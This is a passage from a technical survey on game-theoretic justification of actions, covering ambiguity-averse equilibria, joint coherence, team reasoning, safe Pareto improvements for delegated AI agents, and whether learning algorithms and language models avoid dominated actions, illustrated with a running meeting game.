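The agents considered so far trust that the true distribution is somewhere in their belief set. Formenti's agents regard every model in the set as an approximation that may be wrong. To evaluate action *a* under model *q*, such an agent considers every distribution *p* and finds the lowest value of

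expected payoff of *a* under *p* + *c*(*p*, *q*),

where *c* is a penalty that grows as *p* moves away from *q*. A smaller penalty means a greater fear that the model is wrong. The agent then combines the results for its different models, for example by taking the lowest.

This fear can lead an agent to abandon a familiar action. In Formenti's counterexample, Row can choose H, which pays 1 if Column plays L and 0 if Column plays R, or T, which pays 1/2 either way. Row sees all of Column's actions, and Column always plays L. Let the penalty be λ(1 − p)², where p is the probability of L in the alternative distribution. If λ is 1, the lowest value of H is 3/4, and Row continues with it. If λ is 0.4, the lowest value is 0.4, at p = 0, and Row switches to T. Row's model is correct and its evidence is complete, yet the greater uncertainty aversion represented by a lower λ has made a stable pattern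 unstable. If we ignore the chance that Column confirms, the same kind of penalty in the meeting game would make Row abandon a meeting place that had never failed whenever λ was below 1.

The counterexample depends on the form of the penalty. Row has never seen R, but it can still worry about R because the quadratic penalty for doing so is finite. Some common measures of the distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, make the penalty infinite for any action that has zero probability under the model. Formenti shows that with such a penalty, every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomizes remains stable, but equilibria in which actions vary may not.

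Formenti recovers the original result, that more aversion means more stable patterns, provided that agents observe their own payoffs and, when evaluating an action under a model, consider only alternatives that would produce the same feedback as that model. All these alternatives give the action the same expected payoff, so the worst case equals the ordinary expected payoff. The conditions restore the result by removing what undermined it, the agents' fear that their models are wrong. As Formenti acknowledges, agents that meet the conditions behave as if they no longer had this fear.

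### Belief sets tied to actual play

In a self-confirming equilibrium, the feedback determines what an agent may believe. Other equilibrium concepts tie belief sets directly to what the other agents do or could justify doing. Formenti's survey lists Dow and Werlang's 1994 proposal among the first. Its agents, like Dominiak and Schipper's, rank actions by Choquet expected payoff. In equilibrium, any action that one agent considers a serious possibility for another must be a best reply for that other agent.

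Suppose that Row and Column each assign weight 1 − ε to the other's confirming and leave the remaining ε unassigned. Going to A or B is then worth 2(1 − ε), because the unassigned weight is evaluated at the lowest payoff, 0. If ε is at least 1/2, each agent confirms, and (Confirm, Confirm) is an equilibrium. Each agent correctly expects the other to confirm but is not confident enough to go to A or B. Observing the other's actions would help only if it increased that confidence.

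*Equilibrium in Beliefs Under Uncertainty* (Lo 1995) uses belief sets and the maxmin rule, and lets agents randomize. An agent that knows the other's beliefs should expect only best replies to them, so in a game between two agents, every distribution in Row's belief set must be a best reply for Column, given Column's own belief set, and vice versa. Klibanoff's concept instead requires each agent's belief set to contain the other's true policy.

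Lo's condition allows ambiguity in the meeting game. Suppose each agent believes that the other's chance of going to A is between 1/3 and 2/3. Row can then guarantee an average of 2 with any mix of the two places that goes to A with a probability of at least 1/3, and no strategy guarantees more. The same holds for Column with any mix that goes to B with a probability of at least 1/3. Every distribution in either belief set is one of these mixes, so the two sets form an equilibrium under Lo's condition. Neither agent uses Confirm in this equilibrium, because both can hedge by mixing the two places.

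*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) centres each agent's belief set on the others' actual policies. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each agent's policy is a maxmin best reply to all distributions within a given radius of those policies. The distance between two distributions depends on how much probability must move between actions, and how far, to turn one into the other. If the radius is zero, the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If it is very large, each agent plays its security strategy, the policy with the best worst case against anything the others might do.

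The meeting game shows how the radius matters. Suppose both agents go to A, the radius is r, and distance is the share of probability that has to move. Column allows for a probability of up to r that Row is at B, so going to A is worth 3(1 − r) to Column. Hedging between the two places still guarantees Column an average of 2, so it stays at A only if r is at most 1/3. By symmetry, the same limit applies to meeting at B. Above that limit, both agents hedge in an equilibrium where each averages 2.

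These equilibria exist under the same assumptions as Nash equilibria in mixed strategies. In games with finitely many actions, finding one belongs to the complexity class PPAD, as does finding a Nash equilibrium. For two agents, the task reduces to a linear complementarity problem, a standard form for which algorithms exist.

Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate the concept with a self-driving car that approaches a father and daughter at the roadside. The car can maintain its speed, slow down or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In one Nash equilibrium the car maintains its speed and the family waits, but if the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. If both play security strategies, the car stops and the family waits, so neither moves. With a suitable radius, the car slows down and the family waits, which is neither a Nash equilibrium nor a pair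 of security strategies.

In their experiments, robustness often raised the payoffs of all agents, but it can also lower them. In the meeting game, the agents get 6 and 3 when they both go to A, and only 2 each on average once the radius is large enough to make them hedge.

### How ambiguity could outlast experience

An agent in a strategically robust equilibrium has a belief set centred exactly on what the others do, yet it evaluates its actions as if the others might do something else. Why would an agent that has learned enough to find the right centre not also have learned to trust it? Lanzetti and colleagues reply that the radius of the belief set stands for everything the model leaves out, such as limited computation or mistakes. That is a reason for caution, but a developer still wouldn't know how large to make the radius.

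Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019), in *Incomplete Information Games with Ambiguity Averse Players*, give several reasons why ambiguity could last. The behaviour may keep changing, as when governments change and each negotiation they mediate is different. Agents may also see only descriptions of past rounds that are too coarse to establish how often anything happened. Or an agent may understand the others' policies without knowing the facts those policies respond to. A firm considering entering a market may know what price its rival would charge at each level of cost, but not how likely each level is. Rothe suggests that ambiguity may also arise because the opponent may not be rational, and a theory of rational play does not supply probabilities for what such an opponent will do.

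An agent may create ambiguity on purpose. In an example from Hanany and colleagues, a large country wants two small ones to make peace. Peace gives one small country 5 and the other 4. If talks fail, the large country can punish one of the two, which gives that country 0 and the other 10, or stay neutral, which gives each 6. If both small countries know the probabilities of each response, at least one of them prefers failure, because their payoffs add up to 9 under peace and to at least 10 if talks fail. But if the large country hides how it will choose, each small country may fear that it is the likely target, and with enough ambiguity aversion both make peace.

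The changing-behaviour reply applies to AI agents whose developers sometimes replace the underlying model. The coarse-observation reply applies to agents that see only whether a transaction went through. Neither covers two agents with fixed policies that see each other's actions in every round. Such agents could learn the frequencies of each other's actions as precisely as they liked, so any remaining ambiguity would have to concern situations that have not yet come up or the reliability of the evidence.

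## Can a group justify a joint action that its members cannot justify separately?

Rationalizability applies to each agent's action separately, so the failed meeting (A, B) is rationalizable in the meeting game. Theorists have also proposed standards for the joint action as a whole. Some require the agents' beliefs to be consistent with one another, and others start from what would be good for all the agents.

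### Joint coherence

In *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, Nau and McCardle (1990) judge a joint action by whether an outsider could profit from it without risk. When an agent takes one action instead of another, they infer that it prefers the payoffs of the action it took. If payoffs are amounts of money, the agent should then accept a small bet that applies only if it takes that action and pays it that action's payoff minus the other's. The outsider can combine such bets in any amounts and with any of the agents. A joint action is jointly coherent if no combination wins the outsider money at that joint action without risking a loss at another.

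Every joint action in which Row confirms fails this test. The table lists what Row receives if it confirms and the bettor has chosen one unit of the bet comparing Confirm with A and two units of the bet comparing Confirm with B.

| Row's bets | Column goes to A | Column goes to B | Column confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm instead of A, one unit | −5 | 1 | −1 |
| Confirm instead of B, two units | 2 | −4 | −2 |
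| **Total** | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The bettor wins 3 if Row confirms and breaks even otherwise. The bets are in the same proportions as the mix of A and B that dominates Confirm.

In other games the bettor has to bet with both agents. Nau and McCardle take an example from Bernheim in which Row plays T if it expects R, Column plays R if it expects B, Row plays B if it expects L, and Column plays L if it expects T. All four actions are rationalizable, because each is a best reply to another. But each agent expects to outguess the other. Whichever of these actions the two agents choose, the bettor can win 12 from one and lose 9 to the other, a net gain of 3. In the only jointly coherent outcome, both agents play their remaining, middle action.

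By the main theorem, a joint action is jointly coherent exactly when it has positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each agent only its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by doing something else when the others do as they are told. By a standard result on linear inequalities, the bettor has no riskless way to profit from a joint action exactly when some distribution gives that action positive probability and leaves none of the agents' bets with a negative expected payoff. The theorem follows because such a distribution is a correlated equilibrium.

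(A, B) passes because the bettor can win money there only through a bet that applies when Row goes to A or when Column goes to B, and the bettor loses money on any such bet if the two agents meet at that place. A correlated equilibrium can produce (A, B) half the time, with (A, A) and (B, B) a quarter of the time each. If the mediator sends Row to A, Column is there with probability 1/3, which is just enough for Row to obey.

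In the meeting game, then, joint coherence permits the same four joint actions as rationalizability with precise beliefs. It rules out beliefs that could not come from a common source, but agents whose beliefs do come from a common source can still go to different places.

With three or more agents, joint coherence can also permit actions that rationalizability rules out, if rationalizability requires each agent to treat the others' choices as independent. In an example that Nau and McCardle adapt from Aumann, all three agents get 2 if the first two match their actions in either of two ways and the third plays c. The third agent can justify c only if it gives each way of matching a probability of at least 1/3. If the first two choose independently, the less likely way has a probability of at most 1/4. The third agent can therefore justify c only by believing that the other two coordinate.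 If they do coordinate and the third plays c, all three do better than in any Nash equilibrium.

### Does the betting argument apply to maxmin agents?

Suppose Row uses maxmin and confirms because it has no idea where Column will go. This doesn't commit Row to the bet comparing Confirm with A, on which it would lose 5 if Column went to A. Row would refuse both this bet and the one comparing Confirm with B, so the bettor can't make a riskless profit. The argument against Confirm depends on the assumption that choosing an action means accepting the bets, which a maxmin agent can reject.

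Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, acknowledges that an agent's choice reveals a preference of the required kind only if its beliefs are precise. Nau therefore supposes that agents offer their bets before their beliefs are precise, but expect to have precise beliefs by the time they act. The remaining imprecision belongs to an observer who knows only the bets.

For that observer, Nau treats the whole set of correlated equilibria as the solution of the game. This set is convex, like the belief sets considered so far, and puts upper and lower limits on the probability of each outcome. One of Nau's examples has the payoffs of the meeting game without Confirm, divided by three. The extreme points that Nau lists give probability ranges of 0 to 1/2 for (A, B), 0 to 1/5 for (B, A), and 4/9 to 1 for a successful meeting. A maxmin Row that adopted this set as its own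 belief set would confirm rather than choose a place, because the set includes both certainty that both go to A and certainty that both go to B.

The limits widen if the observer knows less about the payoffs. If Column's payoff from confirming can again be anything from 1 to 2.5, (A, Confirm) and (B, Confirm) become coherent under Nau's extension to payoffs known only within a range, just as they became rationalizable. Risk aversion also widens the limits. In matching pennies, risk-neutral players must produce each of the four outcomes with probability 1/4, but for the risk-averse players in Nau's example each figure can lie between 1/15 and 8/15. These figures combine the players' beliefs with how much they value extra money in each outcome. Nau's *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992) extends the standard to agents that do not know one another's payoffs.

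### A shared signal

Suppose Row and Column both see a fair coin flipped, and both go to A if it lands heads and to B if it lands tails. Each gets 6 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 4.5. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, calls a coin flip the "obvious fair solution" to a game of this kind. Following the coin is a correlated equilibrium, because each agent does best to follow it if it expects the other to do so.

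The coin does not affect the payoffs, so it matters only if the agents believe it affects what they do. Row must believe that Column sees the same result, takes heads to mean A, and acts on it, and Column must believe the same of Row. If Row thinks Column ignores the coin, Row keeps its original range of 0.1 to 0.8 for the probability that Column goes to A, and still confirms whichever way the coin lands.

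But Row doesn't have to be certain. Suppose its belief set contains every distribution in which Column follows the coin with a probability of at least h, whatever Column does otherwise. Row's lowest expected payoff is then 6h from going to A after heads and 3h from going to B after tails. Going to the other place has a lowest expected payoff of 0, because the set includes distributions in which Column is certain to follow the coin. Confirming pays 1. A maxmin Row that chooses single actions therefore follows heads if h is above 1/6 and tails if h is above 1/3. Column's thresholds are the reverse, so the agents always meet if each has an h above 1/3. If h is between 1/6 and 1/3, each agent follows the coin only to its own favourite place and confirms otherwise.

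| How Row decides | Lowest h for following heads to A | Lowest h for following tails to B | What Row does below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, single actions | 1/6 | 1/3 | Confirms |
| Maxmin, complete hedge available | 1/3 | 2/3 | Hedges between A and B |
| Precise belief | 1/3 | 2/3 | Goes to the other place |

In the table's last row, h is Row's exact probability that Column follows the coin, and Row thinks that Column otherwise goes to the other place. A maxmin Row that cannot hedge tolerates the most doubt because it has the worst alternative. Going against the coin has a worst case of 0 for this Row because its belief set includes certainty that Column follows the coin. If Row could rule that out, the worst case would be above 0.

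Beliefs of this kind can be self-fulfilling. If it is common knowledge between the agents that each puts h at 0.4, both have reason to follow the coin, which makes their beliefs correct. But the belief that nobody pays attention to the coin is just as self-fulfilling, so the agents need a convention as well as a coin. Designers could supply both. The shared random seed that sent two hedging agents to different places would bring them to the same place every time if both used it as a coin.

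Private recommendations can sometimes do better than any public signal. In a game that Nau and McCardle credit to Aumann, the only Nash equilibrium gives two agents 7 each. A public coin can't improve on this, because the agents must still play an equilibrium after each result. A mediator who draws one of six other joint actions at random, and tells each agent only its own part, gives them an average of 7.5. The recommendations must be private because an agent that knew its partner's part would sometimes want to switch. A mediator would not help in the meeting game, because the payoffs never total more than the 9 that the agents get whenever they meet.

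### Team reasoning

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed that an agent can begin by asking "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what I expect of the other?" The agent then finds the joint action that is best for the group and does its part. Suppose two agents each get 6 for meeting at A, 3 for meeting at B and 0 for missing each other. Going to B is rationalizable, because each might expect the other to go there. An agent that reasons as a member of a team goes to A without having to predict what the other will do.

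To apply this to the meeting game, we need an objective for the group. If it is the sum of the payoffs, (A, A) and (B, B) are worth 9 each, any joint action in which at least one agent confirms is worth 2 or 3, and a missed meeting is worth 0. Team reasoning eliminates seven of the nine joint actions, including both missed meetings. It leaves (A, A) and (B, B) tied, and if each agent breaks the tie separately, they can still miss each other.

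If the agents have no shared way to choose between the two places, the team's best symmetric policy is for each agent to pick either place with equal probability. They then meet half the time and average 2.25 each, slightly more than the 2 each gets from hedging. Neither agent could justify this policy alone. If Column is equally likely to go to either place, Row gets 3 on average from A and 1.5 from B, so Row should go to A. Column should go to B for the same reason, and if both reason this way, they never meet.

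The coin or a shared convention such as alphabetical order would break the tie. A different group objective would too, but choosing one raises the problem of comparing payoffs between agents. If we doubled all of Column's payoffs, its individual choices would stay the same, but the sum would be 15 at B and 12 at A.

Suppose a convention favours A, but Row isn't sure that Column reasons as a team member. Let w be the lowest probability Row gives to Column reasoning this way and going to A, and suppose Row has no idea what Column does otherwise. If Row applies maxmin to the group's total, going to A is worth 9w and confirming is worth 3w + 2(1 − w), or 2 + w, so Row goes to A if w is above 1/4. The same threshold applies to Column, which would need a probability of 1/3 if it considered only its own payoff. If Row is instead sure that Column goes to B when it doesn't reason as a team member,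 Row should go to A only if w is above 1/2. In Bacharach's account, the team allows for such doubts by choosing the plan that works best given the chance that some members will not carry it out.

Team reasoning departs furthest from individual rationality when the group's best joint action requires actions that no individual belief could justify. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Both agents care mainly about overall quality, but each gets a bonus of up to 4 for choosing the lower quality. If both choose 7, each gets 9. But the only rationalizable choice is 0, which gives each agent 2. Joint coherence also permits only 0, and flipping a coin doesn't change that, but team reasoning selects 7 for both. A designer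 would have to build team reasoning into the agents' objectives or decision rules, because an agent that cares only about its own payoff would choose a lower quality if its partner chose 7.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Even if Row and Column could make a binding agreement, they might not agree to toss a coin. One reason is that each may expect to do better without it. If Row thinks the probability that Column will go to A is above 3/4, Row expects more than 4.5 from going there, and Column may be equally confident that Row will go to B. A maxmin Row with its original range would accept the coin, because otherwise it would confirm and get 1. In 2022, Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for people who delegate a game to agents and have no probabilities for how the agents will play.

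*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) defines a safe Pareto improvement as a change to the agents' policies that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever the original policies were, and makes some agent better off in at least one case. For example, two parties that would otherwise fight over a territory could tell their delegates to accept a lottery that gives each party the same chance of winning it as the fight would.

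In the meeting game, Row and Column could keep their original policies and add an instruction that both confirm whenever those policies would send them to different places. Each agent would then get 1 instead of 0 in those cases and the same payoff as before in all others. They do not need to know how likely a missed meeting is.

DiGiovanni and colleagues implement such instructions with programs that read each other's code. Each program checks whether the other will also renegotiate, and works out what their default programs would do against each other. If both programs name the same improvement on that outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise each follows its default. They prove that an agent never expects to lose by adding this procedure to its program, provided it is certain that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. They assume that agents have precise beliefs, but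 their proof compares the agent's program with and without the procedure against each program the other agent might use. The program with the procedure does at least as well every time, so a maxmin agent has no reason to reject it either.

This result does not guarantee that the default programs stay the same once renegotiation is available. If a missed meeting pays 1 instead of 0, the probability of Column going to A above which Row should go there too falls from 1/3 to 2/7. A Row that puts this probability at 0.3 would therefore switch from B to A. If Column then goes to B, they miss each other, and Row gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got at B.

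### Keeping the game the same

One response is to improve the payoffs without changing the agents' incentives. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) does this with a token game, in which agents commit in advance to what they will really do after each combination of announcements, and then announce actions. The paper assumes that agents don't play strictly dominated actions, and that they play two games in the same way if each agent's payoffs in one are its payoffs in the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. In a version of the game of Chicken, for example, a token game with payments between the players can turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. A crash then gives each player -2 instead of -9, while the highest payoff left in the original game after removing strictly dominated actions stays at 5.

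*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives conditions that rule out this kind of token game for the meeting game. At (A, A) and (B, B), neither agent can gain unless the other loses, so Row's payoffs of 6 and 3 must both stay the same. A rescaling that keeps two different payoffs fixed leaves every payoff unchanged. Payments between the agents don't help, because both meetings already have the highest possible total payoff.

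The agents could still gain by selling a contract to an outsider. They commit to meeting at A whatever actions they announce, and to paying the contract's holder the difference between the 9 they earn there and the total that the announced actions would have earned. Payments between the agents then leave each with what it would have got from the announced actions, plus half the contract's price. If both agents announce Confirm, the contract pays 7. If an outsider who is sure they will do so buys it for 7, each agent ends up with 1 + 3.5 = 4.5, the same as their average with the coin.

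Only the buyer needs probabilities for this. A buyer that followed maxmin and thought it possible that the agents were certain to meet would pay nothing. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that two groups of agents playing separate games could swap contracts instead. The sale must also leave the agents' play unchanged, so they must make no other commitments beforehand, the buyer must have no influence on them, and they must learn nothing about each other from the price.

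Maxmin agents satisfy the assumption that games with the same structure are played alike, because rescaling payoffs in this way doesn't change how they rank their actions, but agents that use the smooth ambiguity criterion may not satisfy it. With the power function used earlier and θ = 3, Row can justify confirming in the original game. Adding 3.5 to every payoff makes the proportional difference between good and bad outcomes smaller, so Row can no longer justify confirming. Row may therefore announce a different action in the token game from the one it would have taken in the original game.

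### Agreeing on an improvement

When several safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) are possible, the agents have to agree on one. Row would like to replace a missed meeting with (A, A), and Column would like to replace it with (B, B). If each agent's program accepts only that agent's choice, they still miss the meeting. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it repeats the disagreement that SPIs were supposed to avoid.

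DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which each program lists acceptable improvements and can vary its list according to the other's program. The solution uses the lowest payoff each agent gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no agent can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting game, this payoff is 3 for both. Row can safely add outcomes to its list that give Row at least 3 and raise Column to 3 but no further, because they give Column no reason to withdraw the outcomes Row likes best. If both agents add such outcomes and can randomize jointly, each gets at least 3, compared with 1 when both confirm. This guarantee again requires the agents to be certain that nobody will punish the additions. It also ensures no more than 3, and the agents may fail to agree on anything better.

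All these schemes need commitments that the other agent can check. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that both agents take part and can read each other's code exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the simplest program of this kind cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which makes it fragile when different developers write the code, though they also describe more robust versions. The same difficulty affects surrogate goals, a special case in which an agent treats a less harmful threat as seriously as the original one, so that a threatener can make the less harmful threat instead. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that this works only if the threatener believes the agent has the new goal.

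## Do trained policies choose only justifiable actions?

Rationalizability describes agents that form a belief and choose a best reply to it. A training algorithm runs a policy, records the reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. This does not require the policy to predict what other agents will do. The results on rationalizability therefore apply to a trained policy only if it acts as an agent with some belief would act, or if training removes the actions that no belief could justify.

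### Holding a belief and acting as if

Here, an agent holds a belief if it computes probabilities for the others' actions and chooses according to them. For example, fictitious play, an early learning rule, counts how often the other agent has taken each action, treats the frequencies as probabilities, and picks the best reply. A policy whose rewards came from going to A may not compute any such probabilities, but it makes the same choice as an agent that expects to find Column at A.

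*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) compared GPT-5.4's choices with the best action against a simulated opponent whose true action probabilities were known. The model chose the best action in 66.7% of the audited decisions. When it was given the correct probabilities, this rose to 96.3%, so it was much better at using a belief about its opponent than at forming one.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines a model's written reasoning during repeated games. Against an opponent that copied the model's previous move, the model ended almost half of the rounds mistaken about its opponent. When it identified the opponent correctly, it learned to cooperate, which was the best reply. Against opponents for whom defecting was the best reply, a mistake did little harm, because the model already tended to defect when unsure and so acted as it would have with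 a correct belief.

A model may also have beliefs that don't appear in its text. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) looks for such beliefs by recording the activations of three open-weight models as they choose their next action in games with random payoffs.

### A linear program for as-if beliefs

Anyone who knows the payoffs can check whether some belief would justify an action without looking inside the agent. Let *a\** be the observed action and pⱼ the probability that the other agent does *j*. The task is to find the probabilities that make *t* as large as possible while satisfying

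Σⱼ pⱼ · [u(a\*, j) − u(a, j)] ≥ t for every other action *a*.

This is a linear program, a problem whose goal and constraints are all linear, and standard software solves it quickly. If the largest *t* is zero or more, the probabilities that achieve it are a belief that justifies the action. If the largest *t* is negative, no belief justifies the action, and the size of *t* is the smallest amount, across all beliefs, by which the action falls short of a best reply.

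For Confirm in the meeting game, there are two constraints:

- compared with A: −5·p_A + p_B − p_C ≥ t
- compared with B: p_A − 2·p_B − p_C ≥ t

One third of the first left-hand side plus two thirds of the second equals −(p_A + p_B + p_C), which is −1. So *t* cannot exceed −1, and it reaches −1 when Column goes to A with probability 1/3 and to B with probability 2/3. Under every precise belief, Confirm therefore pays at least 1 less than the best alternative. The weights 1/3 and 2/3 are also the probabilities in the mix of A and B that dominates Confirm. Solving the program produces either a belief that justifies the action or, through the weights on the constraints, a mix that dominates it, as Pearce's lemma states.

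For a maxmin agent that chooses single actions, we have to search over belief sets. This sounds much harder, but one distribution per alternative is enough. To justify Confirm over A, the set needs a distribution under which A does badly, and to justify it over B it needs one under which B does badly. Any further distributions could only lower Confirm's own worst case. The program therefore looks for a distribution pᵃ for each alternative *a*, and a payoff *v*, such that

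- *a\** earns at least *v* under every one of these distributions, and
- each alternative *a* earns at most *v* − *t* under its own pᵃ.

If one distribution puts Column at B and the other puts Column at A, going to either place earns 0 in the worst case and Confirm still earns 1, so *t* is 1. Confirm, which fails the test by 1 with precise beliefs, therefore passes it by 1 with belief sets. The weights on the constraints in this second program are the α's and β's of Epstein's dominance test.

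Running the program on every remaining action in each round of repeated removal turns it into a test for rationalizability.

Passing the test is weak evidence of anything like belief, since a program containing only the instruction "go to A" passes it. A stricter test requires one belief to fit choices in several games. Suppose Row goes to B in the meeting game, but goes to A when its payoff from meeting at A falls from 6 to 4. Row has learned nothing new about Column and is sure that Column won't confirm. The first choice requires a probability of at most 1/3 that Column goes to A, and the second requires at least 3/7. No precise belief fits both choices, nor does any belief set under maxmin.

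### What adaptive learning guarantees

Milgrom and Roberts (1991), in *Adaptive and sophisticated learning in normal form games*, proved the classic positive result that adaptive learners end up using only actions that survive repeated elimination of dominated actions. They call a learner adaptive if it eventually chooses only near-best replies to some distribution over what the others do, with almost no weight on actions the others stopped using long ago. A dominated action is never a near-best reply, so every adaptive learner stops using it. Over time, the others give that action almost no weight, so they also stop using actions that only it could justify. In the meeting game one step of elimination is enough, because Confirm is always at least 1 short of the best reply.

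Each learner in this account responds to what the others have done, without needing to know their payoffs. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues instead that an agent that observes only its own reward can discover the first round of elimination from data, but cannot discover the second without reasoning about the other agent's incentives. This is true while the other agent still uses its dominated actions. But if the other agent is also learning, it drops those actions on its own, and the first agent can then learn from its own rewards which of its actions have become inferior.

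### Why having no regret is not enough

Many learning algorithms have a weaker guarantee than adaptiveness. A no-regret learner's average payoff approaches what the best single action would have earned. (Regret here is measured over past rounds, whereas the minimax regret rule compares actions before a choice.) When all agents learn this way, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions from which no agent would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout.

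*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) shows that such a distribution can consist entirely of dominated actions. In the paper's example, two agents each choose between two options and want their choices to match, but each option also has an inferior copy. We can think of choosing the copy as choosing the same option but arriving late, which lowers the late agent's payoff by 0.2.

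| Agent's action | Other goes to A, on time or late | Other goes to B, on time or late |
|---|---|---|
| **A, on time** | 1 | 0 |
| **A, late** | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| **B, on time** | 0 | 1 |
| **B, late** | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Being late is dominated. Suppose both agents are late at A in half the rounds and late at B in the other half. Each averages 0.8. Always going to A on time would have earned 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.5, and the same is true of B. Neither agent has any regret, even though both took only dominated actions. This holds for any lateness penalty up to 0.5.

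The meeting game allows something similar. Suppose both agents confirm in 60% of rounds, meet at A in 20% and meet at B in 20%. Each averages 2.4. Had Row always gone to A, it would have earned 6 in the 20% of rounds where Column went to A and 2 in the 60% where Column confirmed, for the same average of 2.4. This comparison doesn't reveal the waste in the rounds where both confirmed, because the successful meetings make up for it.

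The waste shows up under a stricter standard, no internal regret, which applies to each action separately. If Row had played A every time it played Confirm, it would have earned 2 instead of 1 in those rounds. Agents that meet this standard approach a correlated equilibrium, which never includes a dominated action.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that in some games, including simple models of traffic congestion, no-regret algorithms can converge at the best possible rate even though every agent plays a dominated action in every round. The proof uses algorithms chosen to produce this result, so it shows what the no-regret guarantee allows but doesn't predict what ordinary algorithms do.

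### Learners that do drop dominated actions

Ordinary learning algorithms often behave better than they are guaranteed to. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk study learners that choose only among the actions they regret not having played more, whenever there are any. They show that if such a learner's largest regret is below ε, every action it might choose is within ε of a best reply to the other agent's average past play. The learner never computes a belief, but it acts almost as if it expected the other agent to keep playing that average. Confirm always falls at least 1 short of a best reply, so these learners never choose it once their largest regret is below 1. In two-player games they stop using dominated actions altogether. This result relies on a link to fictitious play, and it was still an open question whether that link holds with more players.

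Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, cover a wider class of learning algorithms. They call an action empirically dominated if a single other action would have given a higher payoff in nearly every round so far, and a learner domination-avoiding if it almost never plays such actions. When any finite number of agents all learn this way, the share of rounds in which they play iteratively dominated actions tends to zero. The class includes fictitious play, every algorithm with no internal regret, and the standard multiplicative weights algorithm, which raises the probability of actions in proportion to how well they have done.

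Their theorem covers only actions that a single other action dominates. If Column alternates between A and B, neither place beats Confirm in nearly every round, so the theorem does not rule out Confirm. Algorithms that compare average payoffs still abandon Confirm, because the average payoff from one of the two places is always at least 1 higher.

Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method, falls outside the class. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, Q-learning sellers that set prices against each other captured roughly 70% of the extra profit that a monopoly would make. Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-regret algorithms in the same market for a million steps, and prices fell to the competitive level. They attribute the difference to how Q-learning values an action, which is by its immediate payoff plus the payoffs that follow. Q-learning can therefore learn that a price cut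 leads to a long period of low prices, so it keeps choosing prices that are dominated within a single round.

Whether those prices are justifiable depends on whether the game is played once or repeatedly. A high price is never a best reply in a one-round market, but in a repeated one it can be a best reply to a rival that would answer a price cut with cuts of its own. Developers commonly train AI agents to maximize reward over many steps, so judging a single step by the one-round test can wrongly rule out an action that makes sense as part of the agent's whole policy.

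### Slow elimination

A guarantee about long-run behavior is of little use if agents take too long to reach it. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021), in *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination*, built a family of games called "diamond in the rough" to measure this delay. Here is a version with three actions per agent, with the first agent's payoff listed first.

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
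|---|---|---|---|
| **First plays 1** | 1, 1 | 1, −10 | 1, −10 |
| **First plays 2** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, −10 |
| **First plays 3** | −10, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

For the first agent, action 2 dominates action 1. Once the first agent's action 1 is eliminated, the second agent should drop its own action 1. The first agent's action 3 dominates its action 2 only after both eliminations, and the second agent then moves to action 3 as well. The only remaining joint action is also the best for both agents.

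Suppose the second agent plays action 1 for the first T rounds. In each of these rounds, the first agent's action 3 would have earned 12 less than action 2. Once the second agent switches to action 2, action 3 gains 1 per round on action 2. A learner that ranks actions by their total payoff so far therefore needs another 12T rounds before it switches to action 3. Each stage of elimination multiplies the time already spent, so the total time grows exponentially with the number of stages.

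Wu and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of no-regret algorithms, if the penalty for overreaching is large enough for the number of actions K, then with probability at least 1/4 one of the agents gives no probability to its surviving action in any of the first 3^(K−2) rounds. For K = 20, that is about 387 million rounds. Algorithms with no internal regret can also be very slow, because a distribution can be very close to a correlated equilibrium in payoffs and still include none of the surviving actions. In a game with ten actions each, even 10¹³ rounds of the best algorithm then known would not guarantee that the agents ever play the surviving joint action.

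Their remedy, Exp3-DH, shrinks all the accumulated scores a little each round, so that early losses gradually stop counting against an action that has become good. If every agent runs it, they all but stop playing iteratively dominated actions within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game, even when each agent sees only a noisy version of its own payoff.

### Learning rationalizable play on purpose

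A year later, Wang, Kong and colleagues found faster methods in *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022). To find one rationalizable joint action, their algorithm starts from any joint action, uses sampling to estimate each agent's best reply to it, and repeats the process with those replies. If a joint action survives some number of elimination rounds, the best replies to it survive at least one more, so L repetitions are enough when full elimination takes L rounds. They then start a no-regret algorithm from the resulting joint action and tune it so that eliminated actions never regain significant probability.

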